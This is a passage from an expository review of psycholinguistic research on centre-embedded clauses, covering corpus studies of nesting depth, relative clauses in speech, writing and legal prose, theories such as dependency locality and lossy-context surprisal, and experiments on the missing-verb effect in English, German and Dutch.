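Blasi and colleagues thought that earlier corpora were too small to reveal a limit on nesting, so they searched about 536 million sentences from Wikipedia and news sites. The sentences came from 17 languages, not including English, and ranged from 1.4 million in Slovenian to 214 million in German. The researchers identified clauses with an automatic parser, a program that works out the grammatical links in a sentence. They measured a clause's depth by counting the embeddings between it and the main clause.

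Blasi and colleagues looked at depths from 1 to 20 and found that sentences became steadily rarer with depth, without an abrupt cutoff. At the lowest depths the decline was roughly exponential, with each level rarer than the last by a similar factor. At greater depths the decline slowed and in some languages resembled a power law, a curve on which extreme cases are rare but still occur. They concluded that there is no hard limit on embedding depth.

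This finding does not necessarily contradict Karlsson's, because the two studies measured different things. Blasi and colleagues say that they did not separate centre embedding from embedding at the end of a clause. They give "the girl who likes cars that run fast has arrived" a depth of 2, but for Karlsson's purposes its depth is 1, because "that run fast" comes at the end of the clause around it. By the measure of Blasi and colleagues, even the easy paraphrase "The mouse bit the cat that chased the dog that ran away" has depth 2.

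Karlsson's *Multiple final embedding of clauses* agrees with Blasi and colleagues on the main point, reporting no grammatical limit on embedding clauses at the end of sentences. Each level is about seven times rarer than the one before, down to level 4 or 5. Writers avoid going deeper than three levels in simple styles and five in complex ones. If final embeddings outnumber centre embeddings elsewhere by close to the seven to one found in the Brown corpus, they will dominate a count that mixes the two. A mixed count can have a long tail even if centre embedding stops at three levels.

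The counts in the deepest part of that tail may also be less reliable. Blasi and colleagues noticed that a small proportion of the deepest cases were garbled text, such as badly processed tables, and they had no estimate of the parser's error rate. Errors that hardly affect the count at depth 2 could make up a good share of the few sentences at depth 15.

Blasi and colleagues also found that deeper clauses were shorter in every language they studied except Latvian, where the trend was not statistically significant. In German, the fitted averages are about 6.7 words for a main clause, 5.2 for a clause one level down and 4.0 for a clause two levels down. They had predicted this because they assumed that people try to spend less time in demanding parts of a sentence.

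The other result surprised them. They compared each sentence that had at least eight embedded clauses with 100 random rearrangements of its clauses. Each rearrangement kept the same number of clauses, and the same number with no clauses attached, with one attached, with two attached and so on, but changed which clauses were attached to which. If writers avoided depth, real sentences would be shallower than their rearrangements. In the 14 languages with enough such sentences, the average difference in depth was close to zero. So writers who pack many clauses into a sentence show no clear preference for a flat arrangement over a deep one. These writers could still be avoiding deep centre embedding, because a deep arrangement can put each clause at the end of the one that contains it.

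### Relative clauses in writing and speech

At depth 1, subject- and object-extracted relative clauses are common enough to count. Roland, Dick and Elman (2007) counted them in several English corpora. *Effects of individual differences in text exposure on sentence comprehension* (Stoops and Montag, 2023) converts these counts into rates for the Brown corpus and for Switchboard, a collection of American telephone conversations. It also estimates how many of the clauses contain a full noun phrase, as in "the teacher that the student met", instead of a pronoun.

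| Relative clauses per million words | Writing (Brown) | Speech (Switchboard) | Writing compared with speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-extracted, full noun phrase inside | 3,897 | 394 | 9.9 times |
| Object-extracted, full noun phrase inside | 1,225 | 60 | 20.5 times |
| Object-extracted, all | 2,068 | 621 | 3.3 times |

In conversation, only about one object-extracted relative clause in ten contains a full noun phrase, compared with about six in ten in writing. *Reading as a Predictor of Complex Syntax. The Case of Relative Clauses* (2019) reports that the typical object-extracted relative clause in speech describes a thing and has a pronoun as its subject, as in "the book that I read". The estimates for full noun phrases assume that all relative clauses resemble those with "that", the only ones for which Roland and colleagues gave this detail, but the differences are large enough that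 some error in this assumption would not eliminate them.

The rarity of object-extracted relative clauses therefore depends on which ones a researcher counts. In Switchboard, they slightly outnumber subject-extracted ones, at 621 to 543 per million words. But among relative clauses with a full noun phrase, subject-extracted ones are more than six times as common. English speakers seldom hear structures like "the dog that the cat chased" in conversation, and the sentence with the mouse builds further on that structure.

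### Centre embedding in legal prose

Contracts and laws contain far more centre embedding than other English. In *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022) compared contracts with nine other genres of writing and speech, in a corpus of about 10 million words. The contracts came to about 3.5 million words, according to MIT News. The researchers called the proportion of centre-embedded clauses in the contracts "startlingly high". In *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, the same researchers put the rate in contracts and federal legislation at twice that of other genres, including those for educated readers.

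Much of this centre-embedding comes from definitions placed in the middle of sentences. *Readable Contracts, part 2*, a legal-writing guide from the University of Texas, quotes an example from the 2022 study that begins "In the event that any payment or benefit by the Company". A bracket then explains which payments and benefits this includes, and the reader has to remember the unfinished clause until the bracket closes. Insertions like this can be much longer than a relative clause in a laboratory sentence. However, an overall rate for centre-embedded clauses does not show how many of them are nested inside one another, so these figures are not evidence about how often lawyers reach depth 2.

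Convention affects how often people nest clauses. *Even Laypeople Use Legalese* shows that people without legal training also nest clauses often when they write laws, as lawyers do. Their memory capacity is presumably the same when they write an email, so it cannot explain a difference between the two genres.

### Inferring a cause from rarity

The low counts that Karlsson and Sampson found could arise because people avoid nested clauses that are hard to understand, or because nested clauses are rare for other reasons and people find them hard for lack of practice. At the rate Sampson estimated, someone who reads 5,000 words a day will read one doubly centre-embedded (depth 2) sentence every 50 to 100 days, and will hardly ever hear one. Several theories attribute the difficulty of such sentences to this lack of experience. Neural networks trained on ordinary text also have few examples to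 learn from.

The two causes can also work together. *How language production shapes language form and comprehension* (MacDonald, 2013) argues that speakers tend to avoid structures that are harder to plan, and that listeners then have trouble with those structures because they rarely hear them. For example, English speakers readily say "the toy that the girl splashed", but they almost never say "the boy that the girl splashed", preferring the passive "the boy that was splashed by the girl". MacDonald and colleagues found fewer object-extracted relative clauses about people and animals than about things in all six languages they studied.

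A third possibility, close to Labov's, is that people seldom have anything to say that calls for a doubly nested sentence. They rarely need to identify a dog by the cat that chased it and the cat by the mouse that bit it. The structure could be rare for this reason even if it were easy.

Pronouns offer a way to test the effect of frequency because they reverse the usual pattern. Reali and Christiansen (2007) found that when a relative clause contains a personal pronoun like "I" or "you", the object-extracted kind is more common than the subject-extracted kind. If frequency matters, these object-extracted clauses should be easier to read. The result is in the paper's title, *Processing of relative clauses is made easier by frequency of occurrence*. Stoops and Montag also found that people who had read more were faster readers in general, especially with the sentence types most typical of writing.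 This is only a correlation, like the link between education and comprehension.

*The ubiquity of frequency effects in first language acquisition* (2015) acknowledges that English-speaking children master subject-extracted relative clauses first, even though object-extracted ones are more frequent in English. It still maintains that children learn frequent forms earlier, provided the forms are defined appropriately. The counts for pronouns and full noun phrases show why the definition matters. They also show a weakness in the argument, because a researcher who can choose the category after seeing the results can often find one whose frequency fits them.

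Lawyers read a lot of nested prose, but Martínez, Mollica and Gibson reported in 2023 that lawyers, too, prefer simplified versions of legal documents. Years of exposure have evidently not made the complex versions as comfortable for them to read as the simple ones, which suggests that lack of practice is not the only reason people find nested prose hard. A preference is weaker evidence than a comprehension score, however, and lawyers may understand the originals better than other people do.

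## Theories of why nesting is hard

Psycholinguists disagree about whether nested clauses are hard because they overload memory or because people rarely encounter them and so do not expect them. Some recent theories combine the two explanations. The competing theories predict difficulty at different words in a nested sentence, so timing how long people spend on each word helps researchers decide between them.

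### A fixed amount of memory

The earliest explanations proposed a limit on how much a person can hold in mind at once. For Yngve (1960), the limit was on the number of grammatical symbols a speaker can postpone. Miller and Chomsky (1963) argued more generally that any finite memory must fail at some depth of nesting. Computer programs usually handle nesting with a stack, a list from which the program always removes the newest item. A stack with room for two subjects could hold "dog" and "cat" until their verbs arrived, but would have no room for "mouse".

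A device like this handles every sentence up to its limit and fails on every deeper one, whatever the words. But people make errors even at depth 1, and at depth 2 they do better when the innermost subject is "I" or when only one pairing of nouns and verbs makes sense. In *A resource-rational model of human processing of recursive linguistic structure*, Hahn, Futrell and colleagues (2022) argue that stack theories correctly predict that deeper nesting is harder but don't account for the effect of the words.

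Another version of the idea is that the number of neurons sets the limit. Paul Smolensky showed how vectors, which are long lists of numbers, could represent the structure of a sentence. The vectors must grow exponentially as the structure becomes more complex, so a few levels of nesting could exhaust the available neurons. Others have since found approximations that use smaller vectors, but Lakretz and colleagues point out that these are not tied to any particular grammar or way of analysing sentences. They therefore do not predict which sentences people will fail to understand.

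### Dependency locality theory

Edward Gibson proposed dependency locality theory in 1998 and revised it in 2000. It divides the work of following a sentence into storage (keeping track of what is still needed to complete the sentence) and integration (connecting a new word to earlier ones). Both draw on the same limited resources, so a reader who is storing a lot has less left for integration and slows down.

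The storage cost at any point is the number of grammatical elements still needed to complete the sentence. After "The dog that the cat that the mouse", the reader still needs three verbs and two gaps (after "bit" and "chased"), so the cost is five. This equals the number of open dependencies when objects are included. At depth 1, the cost peaks at three.

The integration cost depends on distance, which Gibson measures in new discourse referents. These are the people, things and events that a sentence introduces, which in practice means its nouns and tensed verbs. The cost of connecting a verb to an earlier noun is one unit for each new referent after that noun, including the verb itself. Gibson reasons that the memory of the noun fades while the reader spends effort on the words in between, and that building a new referent takes more effort than returning to a familiar one.

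For the sentence about the dog, the cat and the mouse, the costs are:

| Word | Storage cost after the word | Link to subject | Link to object | Total integration cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | | | 1 |
| cat | 3 | | | 1 |
| mouse | 5 | | | 1 |
| bit | 3 | 1 (bit) | 2 (mouse, bit) | 3 |
| chased | 1 | 3 (mouse, bit, chased) | 4 (cat, mouse, bit, chased) | 7 |
| ran | 0 | 5 (cat, mouse, bit, chased, ran) | none | 5 |

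Storage cost is highest at "mouse", while integration cost is highest at "chased", where the reader has to make two long connections at once. Lakretz and colleagues work through the integration costs of this sentence and say that the theory predicts a breakdown at "chased". This prediction agrees with Larkin and Burns's finding that people do worst on the middle pairs.

The peak falls on the middle verb only if you add the costs of the two connections. The longest single connection is between "dog" and "ran", at 5. *Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension* (Kajikawa, Isono and Wilcox, 2026) places the integration peak at the main verb, which fits the longest connection but not the total.

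The same calculation gives a peak for each of the other kinds of sentence discussed so far:

| Sentence | Embedding depth | Highest integration cost at a verb |
|---|---|---|
| The mouse bit the cat that chased the dog that ran away | 0 | 1 |
| The dog that the cat chased ran away | 1 | 3 |
| The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters | 1 | 5 |
| The fact that the rumour that the PM resigned is false surprised her | 2 | 5 |
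| The dog that the cat that you bit chased ran away | 2 | 5 |
| The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away | 2 | 7 |

The theory explains why clauses about facts and rumours are easier than relative clauses at the same depth, since each verb connects to only one earlier noun. The sentence about the farmer and the fathers should be harder than an ordinary sentence of depth 1 but easier than one with two object-extracted relative clauses. On this theory, the distance between connected words also matters, so embedding depth and the number of open dependencies are not enough to predict difficulty.

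The sentence with "you" is easier to process because the reader does not have to build a new referent for the person being addressed. Warren and Gibson (2002), in *The influence of referential processing on sentence complexity*, use this to explain why "I" and "you" made doubly centre-embedded sentences easier in the ratings described earlier. Ratings did not differ reliably between names, descriptions and pronouns like "they".

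The result for "they" counts against Fodor's rhythm explanation, since "they" is as short and unstressed as "I" but did not help. However, "they" had nobody to refer to, which may have caused enough difficulty to cancel any benefit from rhythm. Length alone is a poor explanation, because the advantage of "I" and "you" over names remained when Warren and Gibson compared only names and pronouns whose lengths differed by at most one letter.

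Counting one unit for each new referent and none for a familiar one is a simplification. In further experiments, Warren and Gibson found that a graded scale of how accessible a referent is to the reader predicted difficulty better than a division into old and new. The figures 3, 7 and 5 are therefore best read as a ranking of the three verbs, not as exact amounts of effort.

The theory also does not derive the limit itself. The peak rises from 3 to 7 between the usual sentences of depth 1 and depth 2, but researchers have to infer the limit from the sentences people fail to understand.

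Experiments support each cost separately. Chen, Gibson and Wolf (2005), in *Online syntactic storage costs in sentence comprehension*, varied the number of verbs still needed while keeping other factors constant. Kajikawa and colleagues cite this experiment, along with others in Japanese, Slovenian and Spanish, as evidence that higher storage costs slow reading. Grodner and Gibson (2005) found in two reading experiments that difficulty depends strongly on how much material separates a word from the earlier word it depends on. The evidence for integration cost is weaker in ordinary texts. According to Kajikawa and colleagues, some studies found no effect of distance, and others found that people read faster where the cost was higher.

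### Interference between similar words

People might also fail because they confuse the nouns with one another, even if they have room to store them all. Richard Lewis proposed in *Interference in short-term memory* (1996) that people can keep apart only two or three items in the same grammatical role. A typical sentence of depth 1 has two subjects waiting for verbs, which is within the limit. At depth 2 there are three, which is at or over the limit.

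In 2005, Lewis and Shravan Vasishth replaced the fixed number with a more gradual process. Their model builds on ACT-R, a general theory of human memory and thought that other researchers had already applied outside language. The model stores a sentence as separate pieces, called chunks, each with features such as "noun" and "singular". A chunk's activation fades with time and rises again whenever the reader retrieves it. The model has no direct record of word order, so it relies partly on these differences in activation to tell earlier chunks from later ones.

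The reader searches memory by content at each new word. At "chased", for example, the reader needs a noun that can be the subject. "Cat" is correct, but "dog" and "mouse" are also singular nouns for animals that can chase things. The more closely the other nouns match the verb's requirements, the slower the retrieval and the more likely the reader is to choose the wrong one. There is one competing noun at depth 1 and two at depth 2.

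Similar nouns can make a sentence harder to process even when no memory store is full, which is the main difference between this account and a capacity limit. Two sentences with the same number of open dependencies can therefore differ in difficulty. The model predicts that a relative clause is easier when one subject is a person and the other a thing, or when one is a pronoun. Lakretz and colleagues report that experiments have found this similarity effect. Dependency locality theory would predict the same difficulty for "boy" and "table", because each introduces one new referent.

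Similarity cannot be the whole explanation. Thomas Bever suggested in 1970 that doubly nested sentences become acceptable when their three subjects are of different types, as in "The reporter who everyone that I met trusts". Warren and Gibson object that this does not explain why the pronoun has to be innermost, or why a name there helps less. In one experiment, they moved a quantifier, a word like "everyone", among the three subject positions. If only similarity mattered, its position should have made no difference, but the ratings fitted an explanation based on distance better.

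The theories overlap, because Lewis and Vasishth's model includes fading as well as similarity, and Gibson also attributes the effect of distance to loss of activation. In *Syntax*, Gibson now includes evidence that the effect of distance comes from interference. If so, counting the nouns and verbs between two words predicts difficulty because those nouns and verbs cause the interference.

### Surprisal theory

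John Hale proposed surprisal theory in 2001, and Roger Levy developed it further in 2008. According to the theory, the effort a word requires is proportional to its surprisal, which is higher when the word is less predictable. The theory assumes that readers know how common different structures are and remember the preceding words perfectly.

One way to calculate surprisal is with a probabilistic grammar, which gives a probability to each way of building a phrase. A very small one is enough to show how the theory treats nesting:

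| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| A sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb | 1 |
| A noun phrase is "the" and a noun | 0.9 |
| A noun phrase is "the", a noun, "that", another noun phrase and a verb | 0.1 |

The last rule produces an object-extracted relative clause. The noun phrase inside that clause can use the same rule again, so the grammar allows any depth of nesting. The example leaves out the choice of individual nouns and verbs and treats "ran away" as one verb.

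After "The dog", the next word is a verb with probability 0.9 and "that" with probability 0.1. The surprisal of "that" is therefore −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.3 bits. The second "that", after "cat", has the same surprisal. After "mouse", the verb "bit" has a probability of 0.9 and a surprisal of 0.15 bits. The grammar then requires two more verbs, so "chased" and "ran" both have a probability of 1 and a surprisal of zero.

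Summed over the words, the total is about 3.5 bits at depth 1 and 6.8 bits at depth 2. The theory therefore predicts that doubly nested sentences are harder, but without a sudden jump in difficulty, because each level adds about the same amount. A grammar with a separate probability for each depth could produce a steeper rise. In the corpus figures described earlier, about 6% of clauses have another clause in the middle, and depth 2 is roughly 300 times rarer than depth 1. Those rates correspond to about 4 bits for the first nested clause and 8 bits for the second.

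Lakretz and colleagues describe probability as the limited resource in this theory. The probabilities of all possible structures have to add up to one, so common structures leave little probability for rare ones. They give a similar example that omits "that": "The dog the cat chased ran away". The second "the" is the surprising word because it reveals the nested clause.

Changing the probabilities does not solve the larger problem that surprisal falls on the wrong words. In the small grammar, nearly all of it falls on the words that open the nested clauses and almost none on the verbs that close them. English is less predictable, since an adverb could come before the next verb, but a reader who remembers the sentence perfectly still knows that more verbs must come. Hahn and colleagues point out that people have trouble when they leave the nested clause, where the next verb should be easiest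 to predict.

### Learning from experience

Christiansen and Chater attribute the limit to learning. In 1999 they trained small recurrent networks on artificial languages, some with nested structures. Each network read one word at a time and predicted the next from the current word and its own previous internal state. It had no built-in grammar, stack or maximum depth, and it learned by adjusting its connections after each wrong prediction.

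Christiansen and Chater compared the networks' internal states before and after training. Even before training, the networks were biased towards dependencies between nearby words, like those in right-branching sentences, and they needed training on nested strings to overcome this bias. So the limit comes partly from the network's design and partly from how often each structure appeared in training. The researchers measured difficulty by how far the network's predictions departed from the words that the grammar allowed next.

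Christiansen and MacDonald extended the study in 2009 with two larger artificial grammars. Both produced simple and complex sentences, such as "Mary knows that John's boys' cats see mice". One also had nested dependencies, as in German, and the other had crossed dependencies, as in Dutch. The networks handled two nested and two crossed dependencies equally well, but with three they did better on the crossed ones. Bach and colleagues found the same pattern when German and Dutch speakers rated sentences in their own languages.

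The agreement is encouraging because no one had built a human limit into the networks. However, the training sentences were restricted in depth and complexity, so the networks had little practice with deep ones. Each comparison also used only ten new sentences. Bader's experiments suggest that people may find the German and Dutch sentences hard because they have to combine several verbs that each have their own nouns. If so, the networks may have produced the human pattern for a different reason.

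Some evidence suggests that people share the networks' preference for nearby dependencies. Patricia Reeder, following earlier work by Christiansen, taught people one of two artificial languages with ten made-up spoken words. One language had a consistent word order that kept related words close together. The other mixed two word orders, which created centre-embedded phrases. People who learned the consistent language later classified 61.0% of new strings correctly, compared with 52.7% for the other, where guessing would give 50%. The results were very similar with abstract shapes instead of words, so the preference does not seem specific to language.

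Christiansen and Chater also argue that fixed memory limits cannot easily explain differences between languages. Spanish and English speakers, for example, differ in how difficult they find centre-embedded sentences, but probably not in memory capacity. This is a good reason to think that experience matters, but it does not show that experience is enough, because two groups with the same memory could still perform differently if one language marked more clearly which noun goes with which verb. Grodner and Gibson say that experience alone does not straightforwardly explain the effects of distance in their experiments.

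Training on text does not automatically produce human limits in much larger networks either. Hahn and colleagues found that surprisal calculated with GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, did not predict where people slow down on leaving a nested clause. A transformer can look back at every earlier word, so it does not need to compress the sentence into a small internal state as a recurrent network does. Lakretz and colleagues propose instead that human limits resemble those of a larger recurrent network in which a few specialised units carry the dependencies (see the section on agreement errors).

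### Lossy-context surprisal

Lossy-context surprisal keeps the idea that unexpected words are hard but drops the assumption that people remember the preceding words perfectly. Futrell and Levy (2017) introduced an early version, called noisy-context surprisal, and showed that it could reproduce the effect of distance that dependency locality theory assumes. Hahn and colleagues later turned the theory into a model that makes predictions for any English sentence.

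In the model, a reader forgets some of the earlier words and uses knowledge of the language to guess what they were. The difficulty of the next word is

−log P(*w* | *c′*) = −log Σ*c* P(*w* | *c*) P(*c* | *c′*)

Here *w* is the next word, and *c′* is what the reader remembers of the sentence so far, with a blank for each forgotten word. The letter *c* is one possible version of the full context. P(*w* | *c*) is the probability of the next word if the writer wrote that version, and P(*c* | *c′*) is the probability that the writer did write it, given what the reader remembers. The model multiplies these two probabilities for each possible version and adds up the results, as shown by Σ*c*.

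The model uses Bayes' rule to calculate P(*c* | *c′*) from how common the context *c* is in the language and how likely it is to leave the memory *c′*. If a reader forgets the word "that" in "The report that the doctor annoyed the patient", what they remember is also consistent with "The report by the doctor annoyed the patient", which is already a complete sentence. A reader who finds this version plausible will not expect another verb, so they will be surprised by "was".

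In an invented example, "was" has a probability of 0.9 after the real context and 0.05 after the mistaken one. A reader with perfect memory then has a surprisal of 0.15 bits. A reader who gives the real context a probability of 0.6 has an overall probability of 0.56 for "was" (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05), or about 0.8 bits. If the real context has a probability of only 0.2, the surprisal rises to about 2.2 bits. The grammar is the same in all three cases, so the surprisal rises only because the reader is less sure of what came before.

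This explains why a second nested clause should make the verbs harder. Deeply nested contexts are rare, so a reader filling in missing words tends to reconstruct a shallower one. For example, someone might remember the start of the sentence about the mouse as "The dog and the cat that the mouse bit". In that version "chased" is the main verb, so the reader expects an object next, and "ran" does not fit.

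In Hahn and colleagues' model, each word has a probability of staying in memory that depends on the word itself and on how many words have come since. Training on English Wikipedia adjusted these probabilities to make the next word as predictable as possible on average, while keeping the average number of remembered words below a set limit. The trained model remembers recent words better than distant ones and rare words better than common ones. It is therefore more likely to forget short, common words like "that", which often mark nested clauses. Hahn and colleagues used GPT-2 to estimate the probabilities of words and contexts.

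Hahn and colleagues' model limits how many words it retains from a context of 20. When it retains about 17 or more, it behaves almost like ordinary surprisal theory. When it retains about four or fewer, it predicts little difference between depth 1 and depth 2. Between those values, it predicts more difficulty at the last verb of a doubly nested sentence. The main results are for an average of ten retained words. The theory has an adjustable memory size but sets no maximum number of dependencies.

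Individual words should also matter. In Wikipedia, "that" follows "the fact" about 70% of the time but follows "the report" only about 0.7% of the time. When a sentence begins with "The fact", readers should therefore find the nested clause easier to reconstruct and the last verb easier to read. The verb inside the nested clause can also help. Because a report can annoy a patient but cannot cure one, "cured" makes the mistaken version with "by" less plausible than "annoyed" does. Neither ordinary surprisal nor dependency locality theory predicts these effects at the last verb of a nested sentence. The section on reading times describes how Hahn and colleagues tested them.

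If the model is equally likely to forget any word, it predicts the advantage of "fact" over "report" but not the effect of depth. If it remembers only the last few words, and remembers them exactly, it predicts the effect of depth but not the advantage of "fact". It predicts both only when it forgets some words more readily than others. Hahn and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats memory as a string of words, while people may remember the meaning of a passage after forgetting its wording. They also did not test whether the model can explain interference between similar nouns.

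### Storage measured in bits

Kajikawa and colleagues also measure how hard it is to keep an unfinished sentence in mind, but they use probabilities instead of counting missing verbs and gaps. They propose that an earlier word adds to the load on memory if it still helps to predict what comes next. For example, after "The dog that the cat", both nouns and "that" help to predict the verbs to come.

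To measure this, they compare a language model's predictions for the rest of the sentence with and without each earlier word. The average difference, in bits, is that word's predictive potential. Adding these values gives the storage cost at position *k*:

Storage*k* = Σ*i*<*k* D(predictions with word *i* ‖ predictions without word *i*)

The sum includes every word *i* before position *k*. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. A word adds nothing to the sum if removing it changes none of the predictions. Unlike the storage cost in dependency locality theory, the sum can reflect meaning as well as grammar, and some predictions can add more to it than others.

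The researchers used BERT, a language model that predicts hidden words, and generated 30 pairs of sentences with the same words in nested and right-branching order. The nested sentences had two object-extracted relative clauses, one inside the other. Storage cost, summed over all the words in a sentence, averaged 303 bits for the nested versions and 251 for the right-branching ones. In a separate set of sentences with one relative clause, it averaged 171 bits for object-extracted clauses and 132 for subject-extracted ones.

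These results put the sentence types in the right order, but they do not reproduce a sharp break at depth 2. The singly nested sentences had nine words and the doubly nested ones thirteen, so the average per word rises only from about 19 bits to 23. BERT also predicts each hidden word separately, as if the hidden words did not depend on one another. Kajikawa and colleagues call this assumption strong and unrealistic, but calculating the full probabilities would take far too much computing time.

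They then tested whether the measure could predict how long people spend reading ordinary English. They used two large collections of reading times, which together provided five measures of reading speed from roughly 100 to 200 people each. The new storage cost improved predictions for all five, even after they accounted for word length, word frequency, position and GPT-2 surprisal. The storage cost from dependency locality theory, which they approximated by counting later words linked to earlier ones, improved predictions for only two of the five on its own.

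People read more slowly where the new theory's storage cost was higher in four of the five reading measures, as the theory predicts. With the older count, people consistently read faster where storage cost was higher, the opposite of what dependency locality theory predicts. Kajikawa and colleagues suggest that readers may speed up to resolve what they are waiting for, or that the effect depends on the language. Each of the two storage costs also explained some differences in reading time that the other did not, so information about upcoming words and the number of unfinished grammatical links seem to be different burdens.

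The reading data support the idea that storing information takes effort. But they come from stories and articles, in which doubly centre-embedded sentences are rare, so they provide little evidence about why people fail at depth 2. The new measure also assumes that readers remember every word perfectly, and Kajikawa and colleagues propose combining it with the imperfect memory of lossy-context surprisal.

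## When readers do not notice a missing verb

"The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired admitted met Jack" is a grammatical sentence with two nested clauses. The clinic had hired the nurse, the nurse admitted the patient, and the patient met Jack. Leaving out "admitted" gives "The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired met Jack", which has three subjects but only two verbs. English speakers generally find the incomplete sentence no worse than the complete one, and in several experiments they preferred the incomplete one. Researchers call this the missing-VP effect, where VP stands for verb phrase. Lyn Frazier published a pair of sentences like this in 1985 and credited Janet Fodor with the observation.

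A reader who kept track of all three subjects would notice the mistake at "Jack". After "hired", "the nurse" and "the patient" both still need a verb. The next verb, "met", should go with "the nurse", and its object is the patient, so a verb for "the patient" should follow, but "Jack" comes instead. Readers who accept "Jack" are no longer expecting another verb. The effect is more informative than a wrong answer to a comprehension question because it shows what readers expect at a particular word.

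### Which verb can go missing

Gibson and Thomas ran the first published experiment in 1999. Forty people rated how hard twelve sentences were to understand. One sentence was about a manuscript that was missing a page, the student who was studying it, and the new card catalogue that had confused the student. Each sentence appeared either complete or without one of its three verb phrases. People rated the sentences as significantly harder to understand when the innermost verb phrase ("had confused a great deal") or the main one ("was missing a page") was absent. When the middle one ("was studying in the library") was absent, the ratings did not differ reliably from those for the complete sentence.

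Gibson and Thomas chose nouns and verbs that make sense in only one pairing. If readers lose track of the middle verb, they will pair the first verb they meet with the catalogue and the next with the manuscript. Those pairings make sense only when the middle verb is missing. Without the innermost verb, for example, the catalogue would be studying in the library. Readers may therefore have rated the other two versions poorly because their meanings were odd, and not only because they noticed a missing verb.

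People in that experiment could read a sentence again before rating it. Christiansen and MacDonald (2009) showed the words one at a time and asked after each one whether the sentence was still grammatical. When participants then rated whole sentences, they scored the incomplete version significantly better than the complete one, whether or not the meanings of the words showed who did what. Vasishth, Suckow and colleagues point out in *Short-term forgetting in sentence comprehension* (2010) that Christiansen and MacDonald also matched the two versions for length, so a preference for shorter sentences does not explain the result.

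### Forgetting the middle verb

Gibson and Thomas proposed that readers run short of memory and drop the most expensive expectation. In their scheme, an expectation costs one unit for each new person or thing that has arrived since the reader formed it. At "clinic", the reader expects five things:

| What the reader still expects | New nouns since then | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The main verb ("met") | not counted | 0 |
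| The nurse's verb ("admitted") | nurse, clinic | 2 |
| The gap after "admitted" | nurse, clinic | 2 |
| The clinic's verb ("had hired") | clinic | 1 |
| The gap after "had hired" | clinic | 1 |

The nurse's verb and its gap account for four of the six units, so the reader forgets them. The reader then pairs "had hired" with the clinic and "met" with the patient, and nothing seems to be missing. In the complete sentence, the reader takes "admitted" as the main verb, which leaves "met" without a subject.

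The explanation depends on the zero in the first row, which is an assumption. Häussler and Bader (see below) object that if expectations fade with time, the main verb should be the first to be forgotten, because the reader has been waiting for it longest. Gibson's later account, dependency locality theory, does not solve this problem, since it assigns the same memory load to every expected word. Vasishth and colleagues show that it can still explain why the incomplete sentence is easier, if the effort of connecting all the verbs is added up across the sentence. But the total falls whichever verb is missing, so this version does not explain why the middle one is special.

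A limit on general memory should also affect speakers of every language. Gimenes and colleagues tested French speakers in 2009 and found that they preferred the incomplete sentences, as English speakers do. German speakers did not show this preference.

### Reading times in English and German

Vasishth and colleagues measured how long people spent on each word of sentences like "The carpenter who the craftsman that the peasant carried hurt supervised the apprentice". The incomplete version of this sentence leaves out "hurt". In most experiments, people pressed a key to reveal each word and hide the one before. In two others, a camera tracked their eyes as they read normally. Most groups had 40 to 50 people.

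The percentages below come from converting the fitted coefficients for the last verb ("supervised") and the word after it. In the eye-tracking experiments, the percentages refer to time spent rereading those words.

| Experiment | At the last verb | At the next word |
|---|---|---|
| English | no reliable difference | complete version 33% slower |
| English, extra words between the verbs | complete version 24% slower | complete version 7% slower |
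| English, eye-tracking | complete version 47% slower | complete version 36% slower |
| English, with commas | complete version 12% slower | complete version 9% slower |
| German | incomplete version 14% slower | incomplete version 15% slower |
| German, eye-tracking | incomplete version 17% slower | no reliable difference |

English readers slowed down when the sentence was correct, whereas German readers slowed down when a verb was missing. The English effect remained when phrases like "to the bus-stop" separated the three verbs, so it does not depend on the verbs being adjacent.

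German requires commas around relative clauses, so a reader could detect the missing verb by counting them. Vasishth and colleagues therefore added commas to the English sentences, but the effect remained. Another experiment with commas, in Dundee, gave the same result at the word after the last verb. Commas may still help German readers, who have had far more practice using them this way.

Readers can notice a missing verb without understanding the sentence. After the complete sentences, English readers answered between 54% and 58% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. German readers answered 65% correctly in one experiment and 69% in the other. Vasishth and colleagues included the questions only to keep people attentive and do not draw conclusions from them. But the German scores are low enough that many readers could have known another verb was due and still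 lost track of who did what.

Vasishth and colleagues attribute the difference to experience. German usually puts the verb at the end of a subordinate clause, so German speakers often have to wait for verbs, and this practice may help them remember that a verb is still to come. On this view, the limit still comes from memory, but it can vary with the language a person speaks.

### Dutch speakers reading Dutch and English

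Dutch also puts verbs at the end of subordinate clauses, and many Dutch people read English well, so researchers can test Dutch speakers in both languages. If years of waiting for verbs had strengthened their memory in general, they should notice a missing verb in English too.

Frank, Trompenaars and Vasishth (2016), in *Cross-Linguistic Differences in Processing Double-Embedded Relative Clauses*, first gave 24 Dutch students double-embedded sentences in Dutch. The students read the noun after the last verb about 13% more slowly when the middle verb was missing, although this result was only just significant. Then 39 German speakers and 24 Dutch students of English read English sentences. Both groups had more trouble with the complete sentences than with those missing the middle verb, as native English speakers do. Each word appeared at the same place on the screen, so the participants could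 not see how much of the sentence was left.

Unlike the English sentences, the Dutch ones used subject-extracted relative clauses, describing a mother who frightened a daughter who found a sister. Frank and colleagues chose these because a Dutch relative clause often leaves open whether the noun it modifies is its subject or its object, and readers strongly prefer the subject. The three verbs still came together at the end, but subject-extracted clauses may have made the Dutch sentences easier for other reasons.

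In *Judgements about double-embedded relative clauses differ between languages*, Frank and Ernst (2018) avoided this problem by using object-extracted clauses in both languages. Their sentences resembled those of Gibson and Thomas, with nouns and verbs that fit together in only one sensible way. In an online questionnaire, 38 English speakers and 45 Dutch speakers rated sentences in their own language from 1 to 7.

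| Missing verb phrase | English, comprehensible | English, acceptable | Dutch, comprehensible | Dutch, acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.45 | 2.52 | 4.04 | 2.79 |
| Innermost | 3.37 | 2.67 | 3.56 | 2.41 |
| Middle | 3.99 | 2.86 | 3.39 | 2.32 |
| Main | 3.16 | 2.36 | 2.98 | 2.04 |

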